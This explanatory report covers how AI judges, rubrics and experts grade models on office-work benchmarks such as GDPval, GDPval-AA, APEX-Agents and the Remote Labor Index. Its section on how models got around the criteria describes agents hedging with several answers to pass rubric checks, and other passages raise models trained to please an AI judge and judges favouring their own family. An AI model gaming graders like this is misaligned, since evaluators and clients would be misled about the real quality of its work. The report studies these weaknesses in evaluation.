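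Under the simple error model, 58% agreement between experts would make each expert right 70% of the time and the judge right 95% of the time. But the 95% confidence interval for the judge's agreement with experts runs from 54% to 80%. At the lower end, the judge would be right only 60% of the time, and the upper end would require an impossible accuracy of 125%. Ten pairs are too few to show that the judge is better than an expert, though they are evidence against the idea that AI judges always do worse than experts.

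The same judge can appear to match experts well or poorly depending on how agreement is measured. In *RECITE* (2026), GPT-4o and ten experts rated revisions of eligibility criteria from 0 to 4. GPT-4o's weighted kappa with the experts was 0.694, within the range of 0.531 to 0.823 between experts. For yes-or-no verdicts on whether a revision was acceptable, kappa fell to 0.292, with large uncertainty. *RECITE* notes that such verdicts discard partial agreement. Choosing between two deliverables does too, so a judge that agrees well with experts on a rating scale may not agree as well in GDPval's pairwise comparisons.

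An AI judge can also agree closely with an expert on features that are easy to see but much less on substance. *Vibe Patenting* (2026) compared an AI judge's marks for patent drafts with those of a patent attorney. The overall correlation was 0.717, and the correlation was strongest for the quality of the figures. It was only 0.103 for the strength of the claims, the part that defines what a patent protects. The judge's marks for claims were close to the attorney's on average, so the drafts may have differed too little in claim strength for a correlation to show. The study also used only one attorney, so we can't tell how closely two attorneys would have agreed.

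AI judges can agree with experts more closely than people without the relevant expertise do. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared expert ratings of summaries with those of crowd workers and two AI judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. Both AI judges were much closer to the experts than the crowd workers were on coherence, consistency and relevance. On coherence, the crowd workers barely agreed with the experts at all (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.02). On fluency, the AI judges and the crowd workers all agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. These results suggest that a developer who can't afford professionals from 44 occupations may do better with an AI judge than with non-experts.

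### Rankings where the right answer is known

All of these comparisons treat the experts as the standard, although experts make mistakes too. Remeli and Hardt avoided that problem by using questions with known answers. Their main experiment drew on five benchmarks: MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond (difficult exam questions), SimpleQA (factual questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles). They removed any multiple-choice options, so models had to write out their answers. A judge saw two models' answers, without being shown the correct answer, and chose the one it considered more likely to be right. They compared between 10 and 27 models on each benchmark.

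To turn the verdicts into a ranking, Remeli and Hardt used the Bradley–Terry model, a close relative of Elo ratings. It gives each model i a strength θᵢ, such that the probability of i beating j is

1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ))

Two models of equal strength each win half the time, and a model with a strength 1 point higher wins 73% of the time. The published strengths are those that best fit all the verdicts.

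With the small open model gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the rankings from pairwise comparison were close to the rankings by accuracy. On four of the five benchmarks, only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order. The figure was 20% on SimpleQA, where gpt-oss-20b could answer only 4.9% of the questions itself, but it rose to 38% when the judge marked each answer right or wrong instead of comparing two. Comparison had no such advantage with o3, a stronger judge, which did slightly better on average when it marked answers one at a time.

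Remeli and Hardt also adjusted the rankings for answer length, headers, bold text, lists and whether the answer came from the judge's own model family. The order of the models barely changed, even though both answers were right or both were wrong in nearly 60% of comparisons. Rankings based only on those comparisons still put 84% of model pairs in the right order. This is partly because less accurate answers also tended to contain more echo, so a judge that penalised untidiness was usually penalising the worse model.

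Remeli and Hardt leave open whether this carries over to work without an answer key, and there are good reasons to doubt that it fully does. Echo was a useful clue in a pool of candidates that ranged from the tiny Qwen3 0.6B to Claude Opus 4, but the best current models are all fairly tidy, and the remaining stylistic differences between them may be a poor guide to quality. On GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, the rankings were also most accurate when they used only pairs with one right and one wrong answer. Two stage plots can rarely be sorted that way, because each may get different things right.

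Besides ranking models, GDPval reports how often each one matches or beats a professional, which is its best-known result. Remeli and Hardt warn that judge biases may affect such absolute figures even when the ranking is right. An AI judge that was equally lenient towards Claude and GPT-5 could rank them correctly and still overstate how close both are to human work.

Their experiment didn't test what happens when developers train a model to win comparisons, either. OpenAI has trained an experimental version of GPT-5 that did better on GDPval, but the company hasn't said what feedback it used. A model trained on an AI judge's verdicts could learn to get higher marks from the judge without becoming more useful to a client. *Vibe Patenting* likewise warns that a higher mark from the judge doesn't establish that an attorney would see an improvement in a patent draft.

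### Correcting the judge with a sample of expert verdicts

A developer doesn't have to rely on one kind of judge. The AI judge can grade everything while experts grade a random sample of the same comparisons. A method called prediction-powered inference uses the sample to measure the judge's average error and then subtracts it:

corrected win rate = judge's average on all comparisons + average of (expert verdict − judge's verdict) on the sample

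Suppose an AI judge gives a model a 47% win rate over 10,000 comparisons. Experts also grade 400 of those comparisons, and on these the judge gives the model a 48% win rate while the experts give it 36%. The judge overrates the model by 12 points on the sample, so the corrected win rate is 47 − 12 = 35%. This correction works even if the judge favours models from its own family, as long as the sample is random and drawn from the tested model's comparisons.

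Removing the bias doesn't necessarily make the score more precise. If wins and losses are equally common and the judge agrees with experts 65.7% of the time, the difference between their verdicts has a variance of 0.343, compared with 0.25 for an expert's verdict alone. The developer would therefore have gotten a more precise score by ignoring the judge and averaging the 400 expert verdicts.

The solution is to give the judge less weight. The adjusted formula multiplies each of its verdicts by a number λ between 0 and 1:

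corrected win rate = λ × (judge's average on all comparisons) + average of (expert verdict − λ × judge's verdict) on the sample

When the judge's and experts' verdicts have the same variance, the best λ is their correlation, ρ. If the judge grades far more comparisons than the experts do, the estimate's variance falls to (1 − ρ²) times what it would be with the experts alone, so each expert verdict is worth 1/(1 − ρ²) verdicts without the judge. If wins and losses are equally common, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus one. For GDPval's grader, ρ is 2 × 0.657 − 1 ≈ 0.31, so each expert verdict is worth 1/(1 − 0.31²) ≈ 1.11 verdicts without the judge.

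| Judge's agreement with a single expert | Correlation | 100 expert verdicts are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 65.7% (OpenAI's grader) | 0.31 | 111 |
| 70.8% (as good as another expert) | 0.42 | 121 |
| 82% (always right, under the error model) | 0.64 | 171 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 278 |

At its current level of agreement with the experts, the AI grader would replace only about a tenth of their verdicts. In OpenAI's design, that is about 195 of the 1,980 verdicts per model, which would save roughly $17,000 of the estimated $170,000. Even a grader that was always right would less than double the value of the expert verdicts, because it couldn't predict the experts' mistakes.

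The calculation treats every comparison as independent, but GDPval's nine verdicts per task are not. It also needs many extra comparisons for the AI judge to grade, preferably from all 1,320 tasks rather than more attempts at the same 220.

Another approach is to build the judge's error rates into the estimate, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does. In its simplest form, one needs to know how often the judge correctly recognises a win (the true positive rate) and how often it mistakes a loss for a win (the false positive rate). Then:

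true win rate = (measured win rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose an AI judge picks the model's work 74% of the time when experts prefer it and 26% of the time when they don't. If the judge reports a 45% win rate for the model, the true rate is about 40%, found by subtracting 0.26 from 0.45 and dividing by 0.48, the difference between the judge's two rates. Dividing by 0.48 also roughly doubles any error in the reported win rate.

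The corrected win rate is accurate only if the error rates are. Suppose the judge favors models from its own family and mistakes 36% of their losses for wins, instead of the usual 26%. If one of those models had a true win rate of 30%, the judge would give it 47%, and the formula, still using 26%, would lower that only to 45%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* allows the error rates to differ between groups of outputs, but someone still has to estimate them. For a new model, whose style may affect the judge in a new way, that means paying experts to grade another sample.

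## What happens when AI judges rank models on the same tasks?

GDPval-AA replaces OpenAI's expert graders with AI judges, which compare each model's deliverable with another model's instead of a professional's. Each model gets a single score, such as 1866 for Claude Opus 5.5 in November 2026. For most of 2026, the results counted towards Artificial Analysis's widely followed Intelligence Index.

### How a match works

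According to Artificial Analysis's methodology page, every model attempts each task once. The model works in Stirrup, the company's open-source harness, where it can search the web, open pages, run code and view image files if it handles images. It has up to 250 turns, each made up of one message and any tool calls in it. The model can't ask the client questions, so it has to make assumptions and note them in a summary. It can also give up on a task it considers impossible.

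Using one harness removes a problem in OpenAI's original study, where Claude, Gemini and Grok worked in their own companies' apps. However, a model may do worse in Stirrup than in the product its developer designed for it.

For each match, Artificial Analysis takes two models' deliverables for the same task and randomly labels them A and B. One of three current judges (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5) then decides which better responds to the request, or calls a tie. The judge receives the request, the reference files and both submissions, with documents converted to text and page images. Tasks with audio or video always go to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which can take such files directly, so the other judges can't offset any bias it has on those tasks.

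Early matches spread each model across many tasks, judges and opponents. Later matches mostly pair models with similar ratings, because the result of a match between a very strong and a very weak model is predictable and adds little information.

### From match results to ratings

Elo ratings come from chess. The gap between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated side wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

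P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

If A's Elo rating is 400 points higher than B's, the odds that A beats B are ten to one. This is the Bradley–Terry model that Remeli and Hardt used, in different units. A strength difference of 1 in their units equals about 174 Elo points.

Artificial Analysis chooses the ratings that make all the recorded verdicts most probable, so the order of the matches doesn't matter. Chess ratings, by contrast, change after every game. Adding 500 points to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the company has to fix one rating by hand. It currently sets the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600.

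In the late November 2026 table from Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 1866 points. With a 266-point lead over the DeepSeek model, it would be expected to win 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.665)), or about 82%, of their matches. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was third with 1856 points. Opus 5.5 would be expected to win 51% of its matches against Kimi.

The 95% confidence intervals are ±26 points for Opus 5.5 and ±27 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If those errors are independent, Opus 5.5 leads by 10 ± 37 points, and its true win rate against Kimi K3.1 Pro could be anywhere from 46% to 57%. By the same calculation, the highest-ranked model that is clearly worse than Opus 5.5 is Qwen4 Max, in seventh place and 57 points behind.

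These intervals may be too narrow unless the calculation allows for the fact that a model's matches all reuse the same 220 deliverables.

Version 2.1, the current one, also allows for unreliable judges. It uses an extension of Bradley–Terry called Crowd-BT. In the standard form of that model, a judge picks the better submission with probability η (eta) and the worse one otherwise. If P is the chance that A's submission is better, then:

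P(verdict for A) = η × P + (1 − η) × (1 − P)

If η were 0.9, an invented figure, a model whose work is better 82% of the time would win about 76% of the verdicts. Crowd-BT estimates the 82% from those verdicts, correcting for the random grading mistakes that pull results towards 50%. It can't correct for a consistent preference, so if a judge likes one company's style, that company's models will still get higher ratings.

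### What a single scale leaves out

An Elo rating assumes that one number per model is enough to predict every match. If model A wins 60% of its matches against model B, and B wins 60% against model C, A should be about 70 points above B and 140 above C. The formula then predicts that A wins 69% of its matches against C.

Real verdicts don't have to fit that pattern. Imagine that the three judges have these preferences among three models:

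| Judge | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | A | B | C |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | B | C | A |
| Claude Opus 5 | C | A | B |

Two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If a random judge decides each match, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. The best-fitting ratings for the three are equal, so the formula predicts 50% for every pair instead of two-thirds.

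Different types of task could also lead to A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, for example if A were best at spreadsheets, B at slides and C at legal memos. Such a circle is probably rare among leading models, but a single rating can still leave out differences that matter to a buyer. A model that makes excellent spreadsheets and poor slides can have the same rating as one that is decent at both. Artificial Analysis could check how well a single scale fits by comparing the predicted and actual results for each pair of models.

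### A scale that keeps moving

Artificial Analysis has changed GDPval-AA's judges and the fixed point of its scale since adding it to the Intelligence Index in January 2026. In the first version, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge and GPT-5.2 led with a score of 1428, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. The article is from DeepLearning.AI, whose founder, Andrew Ng, has invested in Artificial Analysis.

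Artificial Analysis introduced version 2 in June 2026, with a rotating panel of judges, a turn limit of 250 instead of 100, and human performance set at 1000. In September 2026, the company changed how it sampled matches and anchored the scale again, to keep ratings more stable as new models joined. Version 2.1 followed by late October.

| Version | Judges | Fixed point | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
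| First version, January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | Probably GPT-5 (medium effort) at 1000 | GPT-5.2, 1428 |
| Version 2, June 2026 | Rotating panel | Human performance at 1000 | Claude Fable 5, 1818 |
| Version 2.1, November 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 | Claude Opus 5.5, 1866 |

The first version of GDPval-AA seems to have fixed its scale by setting GPT-5 at medium effort to 1000 points. This is an inference from *GDPval-AA v2*, a wiki article on systems-analysis.ru that lists the model at exactly 1000 on the old scale in July 2026.

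Ratings from different versions are easy to misread. Claude Opus 5 was rated 1861 on version 2 when Anthropic released it, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, another DeepLearning.AI article. In November, the same model was rated 1730 on version 2.1. A 131-point gap between two different models would predict a 68% win rate for the higher-rated one.

The move to version 2 provides a rough test of the original Gemini judge, whose verdicts were close to the new panel's for at least one pair of models. In early June, Artificial Analysis rated Claude Opus 4.8 at 1890 and GPT-5.5 at 1769, a gap of 121 points. On version 2, their ratings were 1638 and 1531, a gap of 107. The predicted win rate for Opus 4.8 therefore fell only from 67% to 65%, although the judges, the turn limit and the scale had all changed.

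### Where does human work sit?

In Version 2, a score above 1000 seemed to mean that a model does better work than a professional. If the scores are taken literally, Claude Fable 5, at 1818, would win 99% of its matches against human work, and GPT-5.5, at 1531, would win 96%.

OpenAI's own GDPval result for GPT-5.5 was lower, at 84.9% even with ties counted as full wins. That rate corresponds to an Elo gap of 300 points, compared with 531 in GDPval-AA. AI judges may have rated AI work higher than experts do. GPT-5.5 may also have performed better in Stirrup than in OpenAI's setup.

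Grading mistakes could also explain some of the difference, because they pull the experts' win rates towards 50%. Most matches pair models with similar ratings, so the judges may rarely have compared human work directly with Fable 5's. The 99% would then depend on a chain of matches through weaker models and on the assumption that a single scale fits them all.

The June announcement doesn't explain how Artificial Analysis arrived at the human rating of 1000. The wiki article describes the reference point as deliverables by human experts but doesn't give the number of matches or the uncertainty. Without those details, the rating is a weak basis for a claim about professionals.

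The methodology page gives no human rating for version 2.1, and none of the 15 highest entries in the November table is human. The current scores therefore compare models only with one another, and we can't use Opus 5.5's score of 1866 to work out how often a client would prefer its work to a person's. Opus 5 fell by 131 points, and lowering the human rating of 1000 by the same amount would give 869. That estimate is unreliable because version 2.1 also changed how ratings are fitted, which may have stretched or shrunk the gaps between them.

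### Ethan Mollick's criticism

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies how people use AI, objected to GDPval-AA in April 2026, when Gemini 3.1 was its only judge. gentic.news' *Ethan Mollick Criticizes GDPval-AA Benchmark as 'Not Good'* (2026), an AI-generated article, quotes his post. Mollick praised Artificial Analysis for its transparency but wrote that having Gemini judge other models on public questions "tells us nothing". He wanted reports to stop using the benchmark.

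The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, summarised Mollick as saying that good data requires paying for real judges. Mowshowitz disagreed and called the benchmark "noisy but fine".

Using a panel of judges works well against random errors, but not against a consistent preference. Suppose two models are equally good, but a Claude judge picks the Claude model 65% of the time. As the only judge, it would put the Claude model 108 points ahead. If two other judges split their verdicts evenly, the Claude model's average win rate would be 55%, and its lead would shrink to 35 points. The panel reduces the bias a lot, but 35 points is still about the gap between first and sixth place in November.

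The old leaderboard had at least 312 entries, counting different versions and effort settings. Having experts grade them all would cost about $53 million, at the $170,000 per model estimated earlier for OpenAI's design. Using experts only to check the AI judges would cost far less, about $34,000 for a random sample of 400 matches at $86 each. That sample would be enough to estimate how often the judges agree with experts and to find large biases, but probably not a bias of a few points towards a single model.

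The evidence on self-preference is mildly reassuring. According to the show notes for *Artificial Analysis*, a podcast episode with the company's founders George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith, the company tested its Gemini judge extensively and found no bias towards Gemini models. The notes give no figures. In *Gemini Takes the Lead*, DeepLearning.AI reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40% on GDPval-AA, behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 57% and the open-weight model GLM-5 with 45%. The judge at the time was also a Gemini model, so any favouritism was too weak to put Gemini first. But without independent grades for the same work, we can't tell whether 40% was too high.

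The November table has a similar pattern. Nine of the top 15 entries are Claude models. Google has one, in fourteenth place, and OpenAI has none, although Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each supply a judge. Self-preference could explain this only if it were much stronger in the Claude judge than in the other two. Claude models may do better work in Stirrup, or all three judges may favor their style.

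Version 2 came out two months after Mollick's first post and addressed part of his complaint by adding more judges. The announcement doesn't mention him, so it may not have been a response. According to Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026), he wasn't satisfied because AI models were still judging AI work on public questions and it was unclear how the company had established the human rating.

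Artificial Analysis's methodology page describes no test of GDPval-AA's current panel of judges, either for agreement with experts or for self-preference. The closest published figure is the 66% agreement between experts and OpenAI's automated grader, which is a different judge. Artificial Analysis has considered both issues for its other tests. In its August 2026 update, it moved some of them to a new grader, chosen for its strong agreement with human judgment. For its version of Harvey's legal benchmark, it tested the three judges for self-preference and found little.

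### Do experts rank the models in the same order?

A few models have both an expert-graded score from OpenAI and a rating on the first GDPval-AA scale:

| | OpenAI's score against human work | Rating on the first GDPval-AA scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 348 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 38.8% | 1294 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 1428 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 1769 |

The scores for the three newer models include ties. The ratings are from July 2026, except GPT-5.2's, which is from January, and the effort settings may not match exactly. Even so, the order is the same in both columns.

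GPT-5 led GPT-4o by 946 Elo points when AI judges graded the work, but by about 250 when experts did. The expert figure comes from applying the Elo formula to each model's results against human work. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons, which puts it 338 points below the human, and GPT-5 scored 37.1% with ties as half-wins, which puts it 92 points below. With a 250-point lead, GPT-5 would be expected to win 81% of its comparisons with GPT-4o. With a 946-point lead, it would be expected to win 99.6%.

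Some of that difference probably comes from the harness. GPT-4o is an older model that may handle a long series of tool calls poorly, and a model that submits a broken file in Stirrup will lose almost every match. The experts' mistakes also shrink the gaps in OpenAI's results. AI judges may also exaggerate the difference, for example by heavily penalizing flaws that a working professional would tolerate.

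The matching order is weaker evidence than it looks, because each of these models is much better than the one before it, and almost any reasonable judge would rank them the same way. All four also come from OpenAI. Comparing AI judges with experts on models from different companies would be a harder test, because those models differ more in style. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 would make a good pair, since experts put Claude nine points ahead on wins or ties and favoured its formatting. GDPval-AA is useful for spotting large differences between models, but it hasn't been shown to reproduce the experts' order among close rivals.

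### Leaving the Intelligence Index

Mollick's criticism mattered more because GDPval-AA made up 20% of the main index from June 2026, more than any other test. According to the wiki article, Artificial Analysis converted each Elo rating to a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so at that weight 100 Elo points were worth one index point.

In June, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 on the index and GPT-5.5 scored 55. Opus 4.8 was 107 points ahead on GDPval-AA, which added 1.07 points to its lead on the index and so accounted for all of it. Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 by five index points, almost three of which came from GDPval-AA. The choice of AI judges could therefore decide which company appeared to have the better model overall.

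In October 2026, Artificial Analysis announced version 5 of the index, which dropped GDPval-AA and two other tests. The company gave no specific reason for dropping GDPval-AA, though in earlier updates it had cited saturation as the reason for removing IFBench and GPQA Diamond.

The change may reflect Artificial Analysis's move towards tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't easily train on. Such tests made up 20% of the index in June, 40% in September and 60% in version 5. GDPval-AA didn't fit that plan because GDPval's 220 tasks are public. Most of the index's weight for office work now goes to AA-Briefcase, the company's own test, which has private tasks but also uses AI judges. The change therefore addresses Mollick's objection to public questions but not to AI judges.

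*The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026), published in Gizmodo, reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro lost fourth place in version 5 of Artificial Analysis's index, which dropped GDPval-AA. Kimi fell from three points behind the leader to 12 behind. The removal probably hurt Kimi, which is still near the top of GDPval-AA, but Artificial Analysis replaced or upgraded several other tests at the same time. Artificial Analysis still publishes GDPval-AA as a separate ranking, and the November table includes models released after GDPval-AA left the index.

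## When does a rubric or a fixed standard grade work better?

Some office work has a right answer, so graders don't need to compare two versions of it. In APEX-Agents, a test from the expert-supply company Mercor, one task is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio, rounded to two decimal places. The request specifies which spreadsheet to use for the share price and which financial statements to use for the earnings. The grader only has to check one number, and an AI judge can do that for far less than the $86 an expert verdict costs in GDPval.

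### How APEX-Agents uses rubrics

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, which 256 experts helped to build. Teams of experts first acted out 33 client projects. Over five to ten days they sent emails, did research and produced spreadsheets and slide decks, while one expert played the client. Each project produced 166 files on average, and an agent has to find what it needs among them. The experts then wrote the tasks, each with a rubric and a gold output, a finished answer that meets every criterion in the rubric.

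A criterion in APEX-Agents is a short statement that is either true or false of the agent's work. Each task has one to ten criteria, about four on average, and they cover only what is essential to the answer. An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, grades one criterion at a time. It receives the request, the criterion, the agent's output and a log of the changes the agent made, then answers "Met" or "Not met" with a short explanation.

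An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. Each agent attempts every task eight times, and its headline score is its average pass rate over the 480 tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, which is also the judge, had the highest score in January 2026, at 24.0%.

On average, Gemini 3 Flash's attempts met 39.5% of the criteria. The 24.0% of attempts that passed met every criterion, so they contributed 24.0 points of that average. The other 76.0% contributed only 15.5 points. Vidgen and colleagues write that failed attempts can still be partly useful, and some surely are, but on average they met only about a fifth of the essential criteria.

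### How often the judge agrees with experts

To check the judge, experts marked 747 results without seeing its verdicts. The judge agreed with them on 736 (98.5%, kappa 0.96). OpenAI's automated grader agrees with GDPval's experts only 66% of the time, but choosing between two memos is harder than checking whether one contains the right figure. The 98.5% therefore doesn't show that experts would prefer the deliverables that meet the most criteria.

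Small marking errors add up when an answer must meet every criterion to pass. The judge marked as unmet 1.9% of the criteria that experts considered met. If such errors are independent, a flawless answer to a task with four criteria would pass about 93% of the time (0.981⁴).

Gemini 3 Flash may also favour its own work. Vidgen and colleagues found one wrongly passed criterion among 84 for Gemini 3 Flash, in line with the other models they checked. With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as 6%. Gemini 3 Flash led GPT-5.2 by only one percentage point.

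Mercor also had experts who had not written or reviewed the tasks do 96 of them from scratch, a check that GDPval lacks. This exposed minor problems in the prompt, rubric or metadata of 10% of the tasks, and Mercor then made the same fixes across the rest of the test. The tasks took 1.37 hours on average, and the estimate of 1.70 hours was about 24% too high. GDPval's time estimates could be off by a similar amount.

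### Every criterion, or most of them?

Suppose the stage plot's rubric had four criteria. Both vocal microphones have a split, the drummer's wedge carries both singers' voices, the wedge numbers run counterclockwise, and the input and output lists sit side by side at the top. Two models each draw plots for three bands with similar requests:

| | First band | Second band | Third band | Plots that meet all criteria | Share of criteria met |
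|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 33% | 50% |
| Model B | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0% | 75% |

Model A wins if a plot has to meet every criterion, and Model B wins if plots are scored by the share of criteria they meet. The two rules can't rank a single band's plots in opposite orders, because a plot that meets every criterion also has the highest possible share. They can still disagree, as in the second band, where both plots fail the all-criteria rule but Model B's meets a far larger share of the criteria.

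The better rule depends on how the plots will be used. If the band's manager checks each one and can fix a fault in a minute, Model B saves more work. If the plots go straight to the venues, Model A is more useful because it produced the only one that works.

In Mercor's results, the choice of rule changed how capable the eight models looked but not their order, apart from a tie for third place on pass rate. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) uses APEX-Agents tasks to compare ways of giving agents tools, and it keeps both measures.

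Neither rule settles how much each criterion should count. A plot that lacks only the microphone split would score 75%. One with misplaced lists and wrongly numbered wedges would score 50%, yet a crew might well prefer it because the singers could hear themselves. The author could give the split more weight, but nothing in the task indicates whether it should count twice or ten times as much. The all-criteria rule needs no weights because any fault fails the plot, which is fair only if every criterion is essential.

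The all-criteria score also depends on how finely the rubric divides the work. GDP.pdf, a test by the data company Surge AI with questions about long documents, has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks. Artificial Analysis reported in September 2026 that the leading model, GPT-6 Astra, met all of a task's criteria only 33.2% of the time. If a model met 92% of criteria and each result were independent, it would meet all 13 criteria on a typical GDP.pdf task about a third of the time, but all four on a typical APEX-Agents task 72% of the time. *DAYJOB* (2026), which has agents produce work such as credit memos and appeal letters, also requires them to meet each rubric in full, but sharing this rule isn't enough to make the three tests' scores comparable.

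### What rubrics do well

Vidgen and colleagues needed to grade 30,720 attempts. Experts would have needed about 5,600 hours to do this, even if they had worked ten times as fast as GDPval's graders. An AI judge can also apply the same criteria to later models without a new panel of experts.

Cheap grading makes it practical to run the same task repeatedly and measure consistency. Gemini 3 Flash passed 36.7% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, but only 13.4% all eight times. For someone who plans to hand over the same kind of task every week, the second figure may matter more than the average pass rate.

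Rubrics also show where the work failed, while a lost comparison does so only if the grader explains it. This advantage shrinks when the rubric is short. *BankerToolBench* (2026), another test of investment banking work, reports that APEX-Agents typically grades its banking tasks on fewer than three criteria and that only 17% of them call for a file. Vidgen and colleagues explain that the answer to many of these tasks is a single number reached through a long series of calculations. Such tasks can be demanding, but a wrong number doesn't show which step went wrong.

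### How models got around the criteria

A rubric covers only what its author foresaw. Mercor's original criteria checked only whether the right answer was present, so a model could give several answers to the same question without losing points for the wrong ones. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) call this scattergunning in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*.

Suppose a task asks for four figures, each of which could be based on a mean or a median. An agent that guessed at random would get all four right once in 16 attempts, on average. If it gave both versions of every figure, it would pass every time under a grader that only checks whether the correct figures appear. A banker comparing two valuations would notice that one of them gave both versions instead of choosing.

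Mercor discovered the problem in July 2026 and removed or withheld the affected scores. Version 1.1, released in September, has 240 tasks with clearer evidence of which answer the client wants. The instructions tell agents to commit to one answer, and a new judge gives hedged answers no credit. Even with that instruction, the new judge cut some older models' pass rates by more than 20%.

The new judge also wrongly fails 8.0% of the criteria that answers meet, compared with 5.3% for a simpler judge. With four criteria per task and independent errors, a perfect agent would pass only 72% of the time. Yet Mercor's rankings page, *APEX Benchmarks*, lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%. Probably either the judge's errors cluster in a few tasks, or Mercor measured them on a sample with unusually many borderline answers.

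Developers can also train models directly on rubrics. Vidgen and colleagues consider the share of criteria met more informative for training than a pass or fail, because it rewards partial progress. But a model trained this way learns to meet the listed criteria, even where they leave out something important. The original APEX-Agents tasks, rubrics and gold outputs are all public, so a developer could train on the same criteria the judge applies. Models can also learn to please human graders, but those graders haven't published a full list of what they look for.

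### Would a client accept it?

With a fixed standard, graders check whether the work reaches a set level of quality. In the Remote Labor Index, that level is a finished project that a client paid a freelancer for. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the test has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth a combined $144,000. The projects include 3D models, architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps.

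The automation rate is the share of projects in which a reasonable client would judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the freelancer's, so evaluators don't need a list of criteria. It is also easier to interpret than an Elo rating, because a rate of 10% means the AI's work met that standard in one project in ten.

In October 2025, the best agent reached 2.5%, or six projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 (16.1% according to The Decoder), 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a rate of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, about twice the rate of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. Part of the rise may come from the harnesses, which were stronger in July than in the first round.

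### Why the Remote Labor Index and GDPval disagreed

Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat professionals in 47.6% of GDPval comparisons. Shortly afterward, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index reached 2.5%. GPT-5 scored 38.8% on GDPval, counting ties, but Mazeika and colleagues found that it completed only 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. The two tests differ in how evaluators grade the work, how long the work takes and what kind of work it is.

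The grading rule explains little of the gap between GDPval and Remote Labor Index scores. On both tests, an AI succeeds if its work is at least as good as a professional's, provided that GDPval's ties count as successes. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, consider this version of the GDPval score the most comparable to the Remote Labor Index. GDPval counts each grader's verdict separately, but under the error model used earlier, using the majority verdict of three graders instead would lower GPT-5's score by only about four points.

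GPT-5 would have scored higher on GDPval if its work had only needed to be acceptable. Experts judged only about 18% of its deliverables to be both worse than the human expert's and unfit for use. If all its winning work was usable, the other 82% would have satisfied a client who just needed something that worked.

Task length could explain much more. Brand and Burnham put the average human time at 29 hours for the Remote Labor Index and 7 hours for GDPval. As a rough estimate, one can treat a freelance project as a chain of 7-hour tasks that must all succeed. The chain has 29/7, or about 4.1, tasks, so a model with a success rate of s on GDPval should have a success rate of s^4.1 on the Remote Labor Index.

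| | GDPval, wins or ties | Predicted from length | Actual Remote Labor Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 2% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 51% | 6.3% |

The prediction is almost exact for GPT-5 but badly wrong for GPT-5.5, and it also fails on shorter work. By the same rule, GPT-5 should have passed 78% of the APEX-Agents tasks, which take professionals less than two hours on average, but it passed only 18.3%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Mercor's reviewers made those tasks hard for models and its all-criteria rule is strict. Still, human working time alone is a poor guide to what a model can do.

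Taken at face value, the GPT-5.5 figures imply that length explains about 34 points of the model's 79-point gap and other factors explain the remaining 45. The effect of length may be smaller still, since Brand and Burnham suggest that the freelance projects take people so long because multimedia work involves many fiddly details. The two tests are much closer in monetary value, with an average of $600 for a freelance project and $398 for a task in GDPval's gold subset.

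Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in the kind of work. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects that evaluators can judge by eye or ear, so its projects tend to involve design, video and sound. GDPval tasks mostly require documents and spreadsheets, and models are generally better with text than with images.

The available tools made such projects harder. Some agents worked on a Linux desktop, which can't run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so they had to use less capable free software. Early agents also had only an hour per project. The organisers later extended the limit and installed more software, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%, so the early restrictions weren't the main obstacle.

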